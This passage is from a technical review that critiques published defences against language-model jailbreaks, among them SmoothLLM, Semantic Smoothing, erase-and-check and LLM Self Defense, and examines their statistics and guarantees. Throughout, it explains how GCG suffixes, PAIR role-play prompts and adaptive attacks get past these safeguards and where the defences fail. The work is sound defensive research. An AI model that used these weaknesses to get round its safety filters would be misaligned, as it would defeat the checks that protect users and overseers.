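| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

Patches do worst on both models, as expected if they often miss the suffix.

With four copies or fewer, changing 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher measured attack success rate than changing 5% or 10%. This happened because the keyword judge counted Llama 2's confused replies to heavily altered prompts as jailbreaks. If each copy had a 30% chance of producing such a reply and the attack itself never worked, a majority of the copies would be falsely labeled as jailbreaks 9% of the time with two copies but only about 5% of the time with ten.

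The released code uses the same keyword list for the vote and for the final score, so a harmful answer that includes "As an AI" could reach the user and still count as safe in the results.

Robey and colleagues also attacked closed models with suffixes made on Vicuna. Without a defence, these succeeded 28.7% of the time on GPT-3.5, 24.9% on Google's PaLM 2, 5.6% on GPT-4 and less than 2% on two early versions of Claude. SmoothLLM brought all these rates below 1%, though for Claude that was a drop of around one percentage point at most. For each model, they plotted the best result from a range of values for $N$ and $q$, so a company that had to fix its settings in advance would probably do a little worse.

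Robey and colleagues also tested the premise on suffixes from two attacks other than GCG. AmpleGCG trains a model to generate suffixes, and RandomSearch makes random changes to a jailbreak and keeps the ones that help. They report near-zero success rates for both against SmoothLLM. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include all four SmoothLLM authors, reports a very different result for random search. The attack succeeded 94.7% of the time on an undefended Vicuna and still succeeded 57.3% of the time when SmoothLLM used swaps. The first paper used GPT-4 as the judge and reported its best settings, while the second used GPT-3.5 as the judge, but neither difference obviously accounts for such a large gap. SmoothLLM's success against GCG is much better established, since Ji and colleagues found that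 only 2.7% of GCG attacks got through on Vicuna.

### Why a readable request survives misspelling

A PAIR prompt persuades the target model through its meaning, for example by setting up a story in which the harmful act is legal. The story is spread over many words, and readers can usually guess a damaged word from its neighbours. Language models can too, at least when the damage is light. If 5% of characters change, a five-letter word has a 77% chance of staying intact, and at 10% it has a 59% chance. The target model can therefore still follow the story and the request. A GCG suffix lacks this redundancy because its effect depends on particular tokens.

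SmoothLLM does stop some PAIR prompts. In their main figure, Robey and colleagues report that it halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it 29-fold on GPT-3.5. The 29-fold drop again comes from the best settings in a sweep. With the settings fixed at ten copies and $q = 5\%$, they got these rates on JailbreakBench requests:

| Target model | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
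| Vicuna | 82% | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 25% |

The drop on GPT-3.5 is now about sixfold, still much larger than on the other models. Those prompts or that model may have been unusual, because a perplexity filter in the same test also cut PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 from 76% to 15%, even though PAIR's fluent text gives such a filter little to detect. The filter hardly affected PAIR's success on Vicuna. In a test by Ji and colleagues, SmoothLLM with swaps reduced PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 from the same 76% to only 33.7%. Halving is therefore a better estimate of SmoothLLM's effect on PAIR than a 29-fold reduction.

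An attacker whose success rate is halved can also try again with a new story. In the preprint's abstract, Robey and colleagues claimed that SmoothLLM set the state of the art against GCG, PAIR, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG. In the abstract of the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, they claimed only that it "offers improved robustness" against these attacks.

### What SmoothLLM costs

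SmoothLLM needs $N$ times as many queries as the undefended model, but the delay grows much less because the copies can run in parallel. On an A100 processor, Vicuna took 3.66 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.21 seconds with ten. The extra computation still costs money, and with ten copies, a customer using a closed model would pay for ten queries per prompt.

SmoothLLM also makes ordinary answers worse. Robey and colleagues measured this with PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning in which the model picks one of two options. At $q = 5\%$ with 20 copies, patches lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%, the figure they quote in the main text. Swaps, which stopped GCG better, lowered it to 64.3%. Since guessing would score 50%, swaps removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing, and patches removed about a quarter. A developer therefore can't get the security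 measured for swaps together with the accuracy measured for patches.

Using more copies recovers some of the loss. With swaps at the same $q$, Llama 2 scored 55.1% with two copies, 62.1% with ten and 64.3% with twenty. Two copies are therefore a poor choice for users, despite their good results against GCG.

Robey and colleagues consider the losses on two other tests small, but Llama 2's scores without a defence were not far above guessing, so they had little room to fall. OpenBookQA consists of science questions with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Llama 2 scored 33.8% without a defence and about 25% with SmoothLLM, at $q = 5\%$ and 20 copies. On ToxiGen, which involves judging whether a statement is toxic, it scored 51.6% without a defence, and guessing scores about 50%.

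The loss is easier to see when the model has to write an answer. Ji and colleagues measured how often Vicuna met explicit requirements, such as writing only in lower case. Its score fell from 46.8% to 18.7% under SmoothLLM with swaps, and to 29.2% with patches. A few wrong characters in a requirement can make the model miss it. The vote does not prevent this, because it separates refusals from answers and does not compare the answers' quality.

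### The variant that answers the original prompt

Robey and colleagues describe a variant meant to avoid this loss. It raises the threshold $\gamma$ from one half to $(N-1)/N$. With ten copies, the vote then comes out as a jailbreak only if all ten answers count as jailbreaks. Otherwise, the variant returns the target model's answer to the original prompt.

Taken literally, this rule undoes the defence. SmoothLLM was designed for GCG suffixes that work on the original prompt but fail on altered copies. If a suffix fails on all ten copies, the vote is safe, so the variant returns the jailbroken answer to the original prompt, which still contains the suffix. GCG's success rate should therefore stay close to its undefended level, which was 58% on Vicuna in this test.

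The paper instead reports 0% for GCG against the variant on Vicuna. For PAIR, it reports 43%, compared with 47% under ordinary SmoothLLM. The appendix with these results gives the same rule as the main text, and the released code contains only the ordinary version. The experiment therefore probably used a different rule from the printed one. The GCG result would fit the opposite rule, which answers the original prompt only if every altered copy got an answer and otherwise returns a refusal. This is a guess, since neither the paper nor the code gives such a rule.

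Robey and colleagues also report that the variant matched the undefended model on an instruction-following test. That would remove most of the loss of quality SmoothLLM causes, but a developer who implemented the rule as printed would get this benefit without any protection against jailbreaks.

### Semantic Smoothing

Like SmoothLLM, Semantic Smoothing answers altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote, but it has a language model rewrite the prompt instead of changing characters. Ji, Hou and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint and published the paper in 2025. They hoped rewriting would remove the tricks that make a fluent attack work while leaving ordinary requests easier to read than random misspellings do.

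Ji and colleagues use seven kinds of rewriting: correcting the spelling, putting verbs into the past tense, replacing words with synonyms, translating the prompt into French, summarising it, paraphrasing it and reformatting it with headings and lists. The target model does the rewriting, so each copy needs at least two calls, one to rewrite the prompt and one to answer it. They use GPT-3.5 as the judge, which adds a call per answer.

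Summarising can remove the fictional setting from a PAIR prompt and leave only the harmful request, which the target model is more likely to refuse. Correcting the spelling does little to a PAIR prompt because there are few errors to correct. For an ordinary request, spelling correction is the better choice because it changes almost nothing, while a summary may drop a detail that the user cared about.

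Ji and colleagues therefore train a small network to choose the rewriting for each prompt. Let $F$ be the target model and $T$ a rewriting that the network selects. The judge $J$ gives $+1$ for an answer and $-1$ for a refusal, and $C$ gives $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacks}}\big[-J(F(T(x)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[C(F(T(x)))\big].$$

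The first term rewards refusals of attack prompts, and the second rewards correct answers to harmless ones. After training, the network mostly chose summarising and reformatting for attacks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts. It has in effect learned to tell attacks from harmless prompts, so its protection depends on recognising an attack.

The 2025 paper tested the defences on saved attack prompts for 150 harmful requests. In this table, the GCG and PAIR columns give success rates, and the AlpacaEval columns give the win rate on ordinary instructions:

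| Defence | Vicuna: GCG | Vicuna: PAIR | Vicuna: AlpacaEval | GPT-3.5: GCG | GPT-3.5: PAIR | GPT-3.5: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 93.7% | 86.9% | 53.3% | 76.0% | 94.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 2.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 1.3% | 33.7% | 74.3% |
| Paraphrasing only | 15.3% | 44.0% | 76.0% | 7.7% | 38.7% | 82.3% |
| Summarising only | 5.3% | 26.7% | 63.1% | 4.3% | 8.7% | 76.7% |
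| Rewriting chosen at random | 8.7% | 46.7% | 68.2% | 9.3% | 30.7% | 81.4% |
| Rewriting chosen by the network | 4.0% | 22.0% | 84.4% | 4.0% | 6.7% | 87.3% |

SmoothLLM with swaps remains slightly better against GCG. Against PAIR, paraphrasing does about as well as swaps, and summarising does much better. A summary often drops the story that a PAIR prompt depends on, while a paraphrase keeps it. Using the trained network to choose the type of rewriting gives the best results against PAIR and has the least downside for ordinary users.

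Paraphrasing also lets through more GCG attacks than swaps do, apparently because it often turns the nonsense suffix into a readable instruction. In another experiment, Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts. In 83 cases the paraphrase contained a recognisable strategy, such as asking for the answer as computer code or as a poem, and in the other 17 the suffix had disappeared.

They then checked whether these readings matched the original suffix's effect on the model. People saw Vicuna's answer to a GCG prompt and paraphrases of two prompts that combined the same request with different suffixes, then chose which paraphrase matched the answer. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. GCG suffixes therefore seem to carry some meaning for the model. A paraphrase can turn that meaning into a fluent attack, while random character changes are more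 likely to destroy the meaning.

The tests favour the trained network because its training included two of the attacks used in the evaluation, though not the same prompts. In the preprint, Ji and colleagues trained it on 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 harmless ones. The network also reduced the success of an attack outside the training set, Liu's AutoDAN, from 100% to 26% on Vicuna, but summarising every prompt reduced it to 28%.

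The saved prompts also make Semantic Smoothing look stronger than it is against a fresh attack. In the preprint, saved PAIR prompts succeeded 100% of the time on an undefended Vicuna and 20% of the time when the network chose the rewriting. Ji and colleagues also ran PAIR afresh, which lets the attack adjust to the defence. It then succeeded 76% of the time with no defence, 48% with SmoothLLM using swaps and 34% with Semantic Smoothing. Semantic Smoothing's advantage over SmoothLLM on PAIR therefore fell from 26 percentage points with saved prompts to 14 with the fresh attack.

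## What SmoothLLM's guarantee proves and what it assumes

Tests cover only the attacks that someone ran. Robey and colleagues also give SmoothLLM a mathematical guarantee, a formula for the chance that it returns a safe answer to a prompt with an attack suffix, even one that nobody has found yet. The formula relies on what they call a simplifying assumption about how fragile the suffix is.

Suppose a request $G$ followed by a suffix $S$ jailbreaks the target model $F$. The suffix is $k$-unstable if, for every string $S'$ of the same length,

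$$J(F([G;S'])) = 0 \iff d_H(S,S') \ge k.$$

Here $J$ is the judge, and the Hamming distance $d_H$ counts the positions where the two strings differ. A 5-unstable suffix still works with four characters changed but always fails with five or more.

### What the vote does

Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the target model answers one altered copy safely. (The formula for judges' errors used the same letter for an attack's true success rate.) SmoothLLM alters each copy independently, so the chance that a particular set of $j$ copies is jailbroken and the other $N-j$ are safe is $(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{N-j}$. There are $\binom{N}{j}$ such sets. A tie counts as safe, so the defence fails only when more than half the copies are jailbroken:

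$$\Pr[\text{defence holds}] = 1-\sum_{j>N/2}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\alpha^{N-j}.$$

| One copy ($\alpha$) | Ten copies | Twenty copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| 0.4 | 0.367 | 0.245 |
| 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.003 |

Voting makes the likelier outcome even more likely, so it helps only when $\alpha$ is above a break-even point. With ten copies, that point is about 0.42, slightly below one half because ties count as successes for the defence. Below it, a single altered copy would protect the user better than ten.

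Even a 37% chance of a safe answer is an improvement when a suffix always beats the undefended model. But SmoothLLM can make an attack that works only part of the time more successful. If a fluent prompt succeeds on 60% of tries and misspellings don't change that rate, SmoothLLM raises its success rate to 63% with ten copies and about 76% with twenty.

This calculation assumes nothing about the attack. It relies on the copies being independent and holds for any prompt whose $\alpha$ is known.

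Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a simpler condition for the same vote. Their defence damages characters or words in each copy, then repairs the copy with the rewritings used in Semantic Smoothing. The theorem applies to any defence that takes a majority vote over independent copies. The vote fails with probability at most $\delta$ if

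$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although they call the bound tight. For ten copies and a 5% chance of failure, it requires $\alpha \ge 0.89$, while the exact formula requires only about 0.70. With fewer than six copies, it would require an $\alpha$ above 1, so it gives no guarantee for SmoothLLM's two-copy setting.

The theorem proves a result about voting, but it doesn't show that $\alpha$ is ever that high. For that, the guarantee depends on an unproved assumption by Lin and colleagues that $\alpha$ grows at least in proportion to the share of the prompt that the defence changes, $\alpha(q) \ge \alpha(0) + Lq$. They call $L$ a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so it cannot ensure that $\alpha$ rises. For a PAIR prompt that survives misspelling, $L$ could be close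 to zero. Lin and colleagues also argue that the repair step raises $L$ because it makes further changes to the prompt. This is doubtful for GCG, since Ji and colleagues found that paraphrasing often turned a suffix into a readable instruction.

### How many changes land in the suffix

Under $k$-instability, Robey and colleagues can calculate $\alpha$ for swaps. SmoothLLM picks $M = \lfloor qm \rfloor$ positions in a prompt of $m$ characters, of which $m_S$ belong to the suffix. The number $X$ of chosen positions that fall inside the suffix has a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red balls in a handful drawn from an urn:

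$$\Pr[X=i] = \binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\bigg/\binom{m}{M}.$$

A random replacement may happen to match the old character, which has a chance of 1 in 100 with SmoothLLM's set of 100 characters. The copy is safe if at least $k$ suffix characters really change, so

$$\alpha = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\Pr[X=i]\sum_{\ell=k}^{i}\binom{i}{\ell}\,0.99^{\ell}\,0.01^{\,i-\ell}.$$

(The SmoothLLM preprint has $\binom{M}{i}$ where $\binom{m_S}{i}$ should be, and *Breaking the Assumptions* repeats the slip. For the Llama 2 prompts below at $q = 10\%$, the misprinted probabilities would add up to about 0.00002 instead of 1. Kumarappan and Mehrotra have the correct form.)

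For the average Llama 2 prompt, with 168 characters including a suffix of 95, the corrected formula gives:

| $k$ | $\alpha$ at $q=5\%$ | Ten copies | $\alpha$ at $q=10\%$ | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.008 | almost 0 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

At $q=5\%$, SmoothLLM alters eight characters, and all eight must land in the suffix to stop an 8-unstable attack. If $k$ is larger than $M$, $\alpha$ is zero and extra copies do not help.

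On average, SmoothLLM changes about $q\,m_S$ suffix characters, so protection depends mainly on whether $q\,m_S$ is comfortably above $k$, and the length of the whole prompt matters little. A shorter suffix with the same $k$ would be harder to stop. A company running SmoothLLM doesn't know the $k$ of the next suffix it will face, so it cannot determine its level of protection from this table.

### Are suffixes k-unstable?

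GCG suffixes almost certainly don't meet the definition if it is taken literally. A second GCG suffix of the same length for the same request would differ from the first in nearly every character and would still work, although under the definition it must fail. Random swaps will practically never produce that second suffix, so the calculation is little affected, but the assumption has to be about random changes rather than all possible ones. The definition also covers only changes to the suffix, while SmoothLLM changes the request too.

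Kumarappan and Mehrotra's relaxation, published in November 2025, deals with both points. A suffix is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if an altered copy with at least $k$ changed suffix characters still jailbreaks the model with probability at most $\varepsilon$. They assume the worst about copies with fewer changes, that all of them are jailbroken, which gives

$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\Pr[X \ge k].$$

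Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero brings back the original assumption.

They then altered GCG suffixes made for 500 harmful requests and measured how the success rate on Llama 2 7B fell with the number of changed characters. They fitted these curves:

$$\text{swaps: } 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.0133, \qquad \text{patches: } 0.165\,e^{-0.112k}+0.0427.$$

The exponential shape would arise if a few characters in the suffix were critical and each change had a fixed chance of hitting one. The fitted rates imply a chance of about 31% per swapped character and 11% per patched one. Both curves level off above zero, at 1.3% and 4.3%, so some altered suffixes keep working however many characters change. The curves should agree at $k=0$, where nothing has changed, but they start at 31% and 21%, so they are probably unreliable for very small changes.

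For a company that accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the curve for swaps gives $k=6$. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example has a 240-character prompt, a 100-character suffix and $q = 10\%$, and they recommend ten copies for a 95% guarantee. By their own formula, $\alpha$ is at least 0.93 and two copies already give 99.5%. Patches cannot meet the same $\varepsilon$, because the curve for patches gives $k=28$ and the patch is only 24 characters long.

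I would not trust the 99.5%, and the reason matters for any guarantee of this type.

The definition of $(k,\varepsilon)$-instability concerns a single suffix, but the fitted curve is an average over many. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive every change and the other 95% never survive. The average success rate is then 5% on one copy and stays at 5% after a vote over any number of copies. Applying the voting formula to the average would give about three successes in a million with ten copies. With two copies, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.6% on GCG's success rate for the average Llama 2 prompt, but Robey and colleagues measured 3.1%. That gap is consistent with this problem, though some of it may come from their keyword judge.

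Kumarappan and Mehrotra also acknowledge that they tested only models with 7 billion parameters, that their attacker does not adapt to the defence, and that each new combination of model and attack needs its own curve. PAIR's success fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher rate. A company can therefore use the method to describe attacks it has already collected, but the result does not extend to a new kind of attack.

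### Bounds that hold for any attack

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of fragility and limits only how many characters or tokens the attacker may change. But it certifies a safety detector that reads randomly altered copies of the prompt, not the target model's answers.

The simplest version replaces each token with a blank with probability $\beta$ before the detector reads the text. If an attacker has changed $d$ tokens, the blanks hide all of them with probability $\beta^d$, and the altered copy then looks just like a copy of the original prompt. In the worst case, the detector misses the attack in every other copy. If it flags a share $p_A$ of the copies of the original harmful request, it therefore flags at least

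$$p_A - (1-\beta^d)$$

of the copies of the attacked one. For other kinds of random change, Chen and colleagues find the worst case by solving a knapsack problem. They consider every detector that would give the same $p_A$ and pick the one that does worst on the attacked prompt.

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a detector that never misses the original request, the guaranteed share falls from 10% after one changed token to 1% after two and 0.01% after four. To certify anything, Chen and colleagues had to set the detector's threshold at 0.0046%, so that it blocks a prompt if about one altered copy in 22,000 looks harmful. They chose this threshold using harmless chat questions, but did not estimate the false positive rate on a separate set. In a check on six configurations, raising the threshold to 10% reduced the certified number of token changes to zero. Each certificate also requires a million altered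 copies, whereas SmoothLLM normally uses about ten.

For SmoothLLM's character changes, the certificates cover an average of 2.25 changed characters with Vicuna 7B as the detector and 3.84 with GPT-4o. In a separate setting with heavier random changes, meant to resemble suffix attacks, Llama 3 8B reached 5.26. A GCG suffix adds about 95 characters, far more than these certificates cover.

Better mathematics could not extend these guarantees much. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many characters of each request someone can change before its harmful meaning may disappear. The average was 4.04. An accurate detector should stop flagging the request at that point, but a guarantee based on the number of changed characters applies equally to changes that make a request harmless and changes that disguise it.

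### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a much stronger guarantee than SmoothLLM's, but only for attacks restricted to a certain part of the prompt. Its defence, erase-and-check, runs a filter model on the full prompt and then on each version made by erasing one more token from the end, up to $d$ tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

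If an attacker appends at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so a filter that flags the original flags that version too. This holds whatever the suffix contains, even if it is fluent or the attacker knows the defence. The defence therefore catches at least as large a share of attacked requests as the filter catches of plain ones. On AdvBench, the filter caught 92% of plain requests when it was Llama 2 and 100% when it was DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained partly on AdvBench requests.

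Harmless prompts have no such guarantee. Every shortened version has to pass the filter, and one shortened version of "How do I kill a Python process?" is "How do I kill a", which the filter could flag as harmful. With up to 20 tokens erased, the defence labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Kumar and colleagues generated those harmless prompts themselves and also trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts.

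The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a suffix of up to 20 tokens, the filter has to check 21 versions of the prompt. If the attacker can insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt that is 100 tokens long in total, it has to check about 1,800. If the attacker can scatter the added tokens, even three of them require about 167,000 checks. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster filters that check only some of these versions, but they have no guarantee.

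A PAIR prompt falls outside the guarantee because it rewrites the request, for example as a story. Erasing tokens from that story does not bring back a plain request that the filter is known to catch. The filter may still recognise the story as harmful, but the proof does not guarantee this.

### The August 2026 audit

*Breaking the Assumptions* tests whether the assumptions behind six defences hold for fluent attacks. Before examining the data, the researchers wrote down each defence's assumption and the results they would expect if it failed. They used the 100 jailbreak prompts and six open models from the perplexity test, producing 13,800 records. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and three people checked a subset.

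SmoothLLM's formula gives $\alpha = 0$ for any role-play prompt that jailbreaks the undefended model. The harmful meaning runs through the whole prompt, so the "suffix" is the entire text and $k$ is larger than the number of changed characters.

Four of the six models refused every single-turn prompt without a defence. They cannot test the assumption, because $k$-instability is defined only for prompts that work. The evidence comes from Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1:

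| Defence | Phi-4 ASR | Granite 4.1 ASR | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

Self-Denoised Smoothing blanks out 30% of the tokens in each copy, has the model fill them in, and takes a vote. The sixth defence monitors a conversation for signs of an attack. It was tested on requests spread over four turns, so its results are not comparable with the others. It raised an alarm in only 12% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak, and in 15% of those that did not.

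SmoothLLM made ten copies of each prompt and swapped 10% of the characters in each copy. On Phi-4 and Granite together, 80 of 200 attacks worked without SmoothLLM and 87 worked with it. This fits the prediction that SmoothLLM does not stop this kind of prompt. The result is worse than the one Robey and colleagues measured for PAIR, where SmoothLLM halved the attack success rate.

The rise on Phi-4 is less certain than its $p$-value of about 0.03 suggests. The audit made 30 such comparisons without correcting for their number, and its test treats the two runs as independent although they used the same prompts. In the table of results by model, Google's Gemma 4 also went from 0% to 5% under the perplexity filter, and DeepSeek-R1 from 0% to 11% under erase-and-check. The defences cannot have caused these rises, because both only block prompts and so cannot make a model answer something it would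 have refused. Random variation in the answers, errors by the judge or faults in the implementation must have caused them, and could have caused much of the 14-point rise on Phi-4.

If the rise is real, it may occur because misspellings disturb the wording that Phi-4 learned to refuse, as the audit suggests. The vote alone could also cause the rise, since a prompt that succeeds on 70% of single tries wins a ten-copy vote 85% of the time. The audit infers $\alpha$ from the final success rates. Counting how many altered copies of each prompt succeed would measure $\alpha$ directly and distinguish the two explanations.

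The audit's test of erase-and-check is harder to interpret. The success rate was 13.16% whether the defence erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and the audit cites this as confirmation that fluent attacks have no removable part. However, every shortened version was flagged as unsafe in 283 of the 1,800 records, and the audit lists 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Under Kumar's rule, one flagged version is enough to block a prompt, so none of the 91 should have reached the user. The audited program apparently applied a different rule. The guarantee does not cover fluent rewrites, and these figures do not show how often the published defence would stop them.

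## LLM Self Defense: asking a model whether its own answer is harmful

*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a language model read each finished answer, without looking at the prompt, and decide whether it is harmful. This filter model can be a second copy of the model that wrote the answer. Perplexity filtering, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check all work on the prompt, where the attacker can hide a harmful request in a story. But the attacker needs a usable answer, so a bomb-making guide usually looks like one whether the prompt contained a GCG suffix, a PAIR story or a hand-written role-play.

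LLM Self Defense assumes that a model that can be tricked into writing harmful text can still recognise it when asked. Drawing on *Jailbroken*, Phute and colleagues argue that the trick works because once an answer to a harmful request opens with agreement, the most likely continuation is further compliance. The filter model starts with an empty conversation, so it has no such opening to continue. It receives no role-play, suffix or instruction to agree, and it only has to answer yes or no.

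The premise also holds only if the harm is visible in the answer. A description of how phishing emails imitate a bank could help a fraudster or the bank's own staff, and a filter that receives only the description cannot distinguish the two uses.

### Two defences with similar names

Self-Reminder, described in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023), puts a reminder to be responsible before and after every user prompt but does not check the model's answer. Xie and colleagues tested it on 58 jailbreak templates from a public website, combined with ten harmful instructions. The reminder cut the attack success rate from 67.2% to 19.3% on GPT-3.5, from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4 and from 14.2% to 5.0% on Llama 2 13B. On Vicuna 13B, the rate fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%, which Xie and colleagues think is because Vicuna's developers did not train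 it to follow human values.

*SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has one copy of a language model start answering while another checks the prompt for anything harmful. The user sees the answer only if the second copy replies "No". Using the better of two checking questions for each model, SelfDefend lowered the average success rate of ten attacks from 65.5% to 23.6% on GPT-3.5 and from 31.5% to 5.0% on GPT-4. The share of ordinary instructions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.3% to 94.6%. Wang, Wu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B to imitate GPT-4's checks, and defences built on it did better than seven others in 55 of 60 tests.

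### How the check works

LLM Self Defense has four steps:

1. The user's prompt goes to the target model.
2. The target model writes a complete answer, which the system holds back.
3. The system pastes the answer into a fixed template and sends it to the filter model. The basic template asks "Does the following text contain harmful content" and requests one of two replies, "Yes, this is harmful" or "No, this is not harmful".
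4. If the reply is yes, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets the original answer.

The filter model needs no extra training and no access to the target model's weights, so the defence also works with closed models. It adds one model call, in which the filter model processes the whole answer but outputs only a few words. The user has to wait for the complete answer because the system cannot display any of it until the filter model has checked it.

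Phute and colleagues tested placing the question before and after the answer being checked. A language model processes text from left to right, so a question placed first can affect how it processes the answer. If the question comes last, the model processes the answer before it reaches the question.

### The test on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

LLM Self Defense uses 50 harmful and 50 benign answers each from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. The harmful requests were modified versions of those in AdvBench. The GPT-3.5 prompts put the request in a fictional or hypothetical setting or gave it a benign purpose. In one example, GPT-3.5 explains how a spy character would write a phishing email. The Llama 2 prompts supplied the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a description of the harmful text.

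Each model then judged its own answers and those of the other model:

| Filter model | Answers from | Harmful flagged, question first | Harmful flagged, question last | Benign flagged, question first | Benign flagged, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 38% |

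Whether the question came before or after the text hardly affected how many harmful answers the filters caught, but it greatly changed Llama 2's false positive rate. With the question first, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own benign answers, including its reply to a request for the steps to open a spreadsheet. With the question last, it flagged 9%. Phute and colleagues think that mentioning harm first makes Llama 2 overcautious, but they did not test this explanation separately.

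Even with the question last, Llama 2 flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's benign answers, which would make it unusable as a filter for that model. Its 100% true positive rate on GPT-3.5's harmful answers is also less meaningful than it seems, because a filter that answered "yes" to everything would score the same. With the question first, Llama 2 answered "yes" to almost everything.

GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms on 50 benign answers from each model. With so few answers, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. A company that answers millions of ordinary prompts would need a much larger test.

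The experiment does not test the claim in the paper's subtitle that language models "know they are being tricked", because the filter model never receives the prompt and so has no information about whether there was a trick. The table also does not show that models are especially good at judging their own writing. With the question last, each model flagged 98% of its own harmful answers and 100% of the other model's. The defence does not depend on using the same model twice, though doing so may be convenient.

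Llama 2's reported false alarm rate of 9% and accuracy of 94.6% do not fit a test of 50 harmful and 50 benign answers. Four false alarms among 50 benign answers would be 8% and five would be 10%, and accuracy on 100 answers would be a whole percentage. Both figures would fit if Llama 2 had caught 49 of 50 harmful answers and wrongly flagged four of 43 benign ones, so the final count may have left some replies out.

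One possible reason is that Llama 2 sometimes ignored the requested format. Phute and colleagues sorted the replies into "yes" and "no" by hand, but a deployed filter needs an automatic rule for unclear replies. If it lets through the answers that got unclear replies, it will miss some harmful ones, and if it blocks them, it will refuse more ordinary requests. Phute and colleagues suggest restricting the words the filter model can produce so that it has to reply "yes" or "no".

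### What "virtually 0" rests on

Phute and colleagues claim that the defence reduced the attack success rate to "virtually 0". They did not measure an attack success rate, though. They measured the share of harmful answers that the filter caught. Suppose an attack succeeds at a rate of $a_0$ without a defence, and the filter catches a share $t$ of the successful answers. The remaining success rate is

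$$a_1 = a_0(1-t).$$

With $t = 0.98$, an attack that succeeded 60% of the time would now succeed 1.2% of the time. The claim therefore holds if the filter catches 98% of the harmful answers that real attacks produce.

The 98% figure means each model missed one of its own 50 harmful answers. Even if those 50 were a random sample of successful jailbreaks, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed would extend to about 11%.

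Phute and colleagues picked out explicitly harmful answers by hand, because Llama 2 often continued the supplied sentence in the right tone without writing anything harmful. This makes sense for checking whether a filter can detect clear cases, but it leaves out the borderline ones, where a filter is most likely to fail.

The method used to get these answers probably also made them easier to recognise. Llama 2 had to continue a sentence that named the harmful content, and the answers printed in the paper include that sentence. One starts by introducing a guide to stealing personal information and committing identity theft. A filter could flag that text from its opening words alone. An attacker who uses a role-play or a suffix may get an answer with the same instructions but without that opening.

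Phute and colleagues also tried to reproduce GCG, the standard suffix attack, but their search did not converge and produced no working attacks. Their test therefore includes no answers obtained with GCG, and it includes none from PAIR either. The choice of attack should matter less because the filter never receives the prompt, but different attacks can still lead to different kinds of answers. The test cannot separate the effect of the attack from that of the model, because it used one approach on GPT-3.5 and another on Llama 2, although Phute and colleagues write that the results were consistent "regardless of the attack".

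"LLM Self Defense" is a small first study, which Phute presented as a poster in a "Tiny Papers" session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It gives good evidence that GPT-3.5 can recognise explicitly harmful text without special training. Its claim about attack success still needs to be tested on answers that were not selected for being explicit.

### A test in which the defence caught about a fifth

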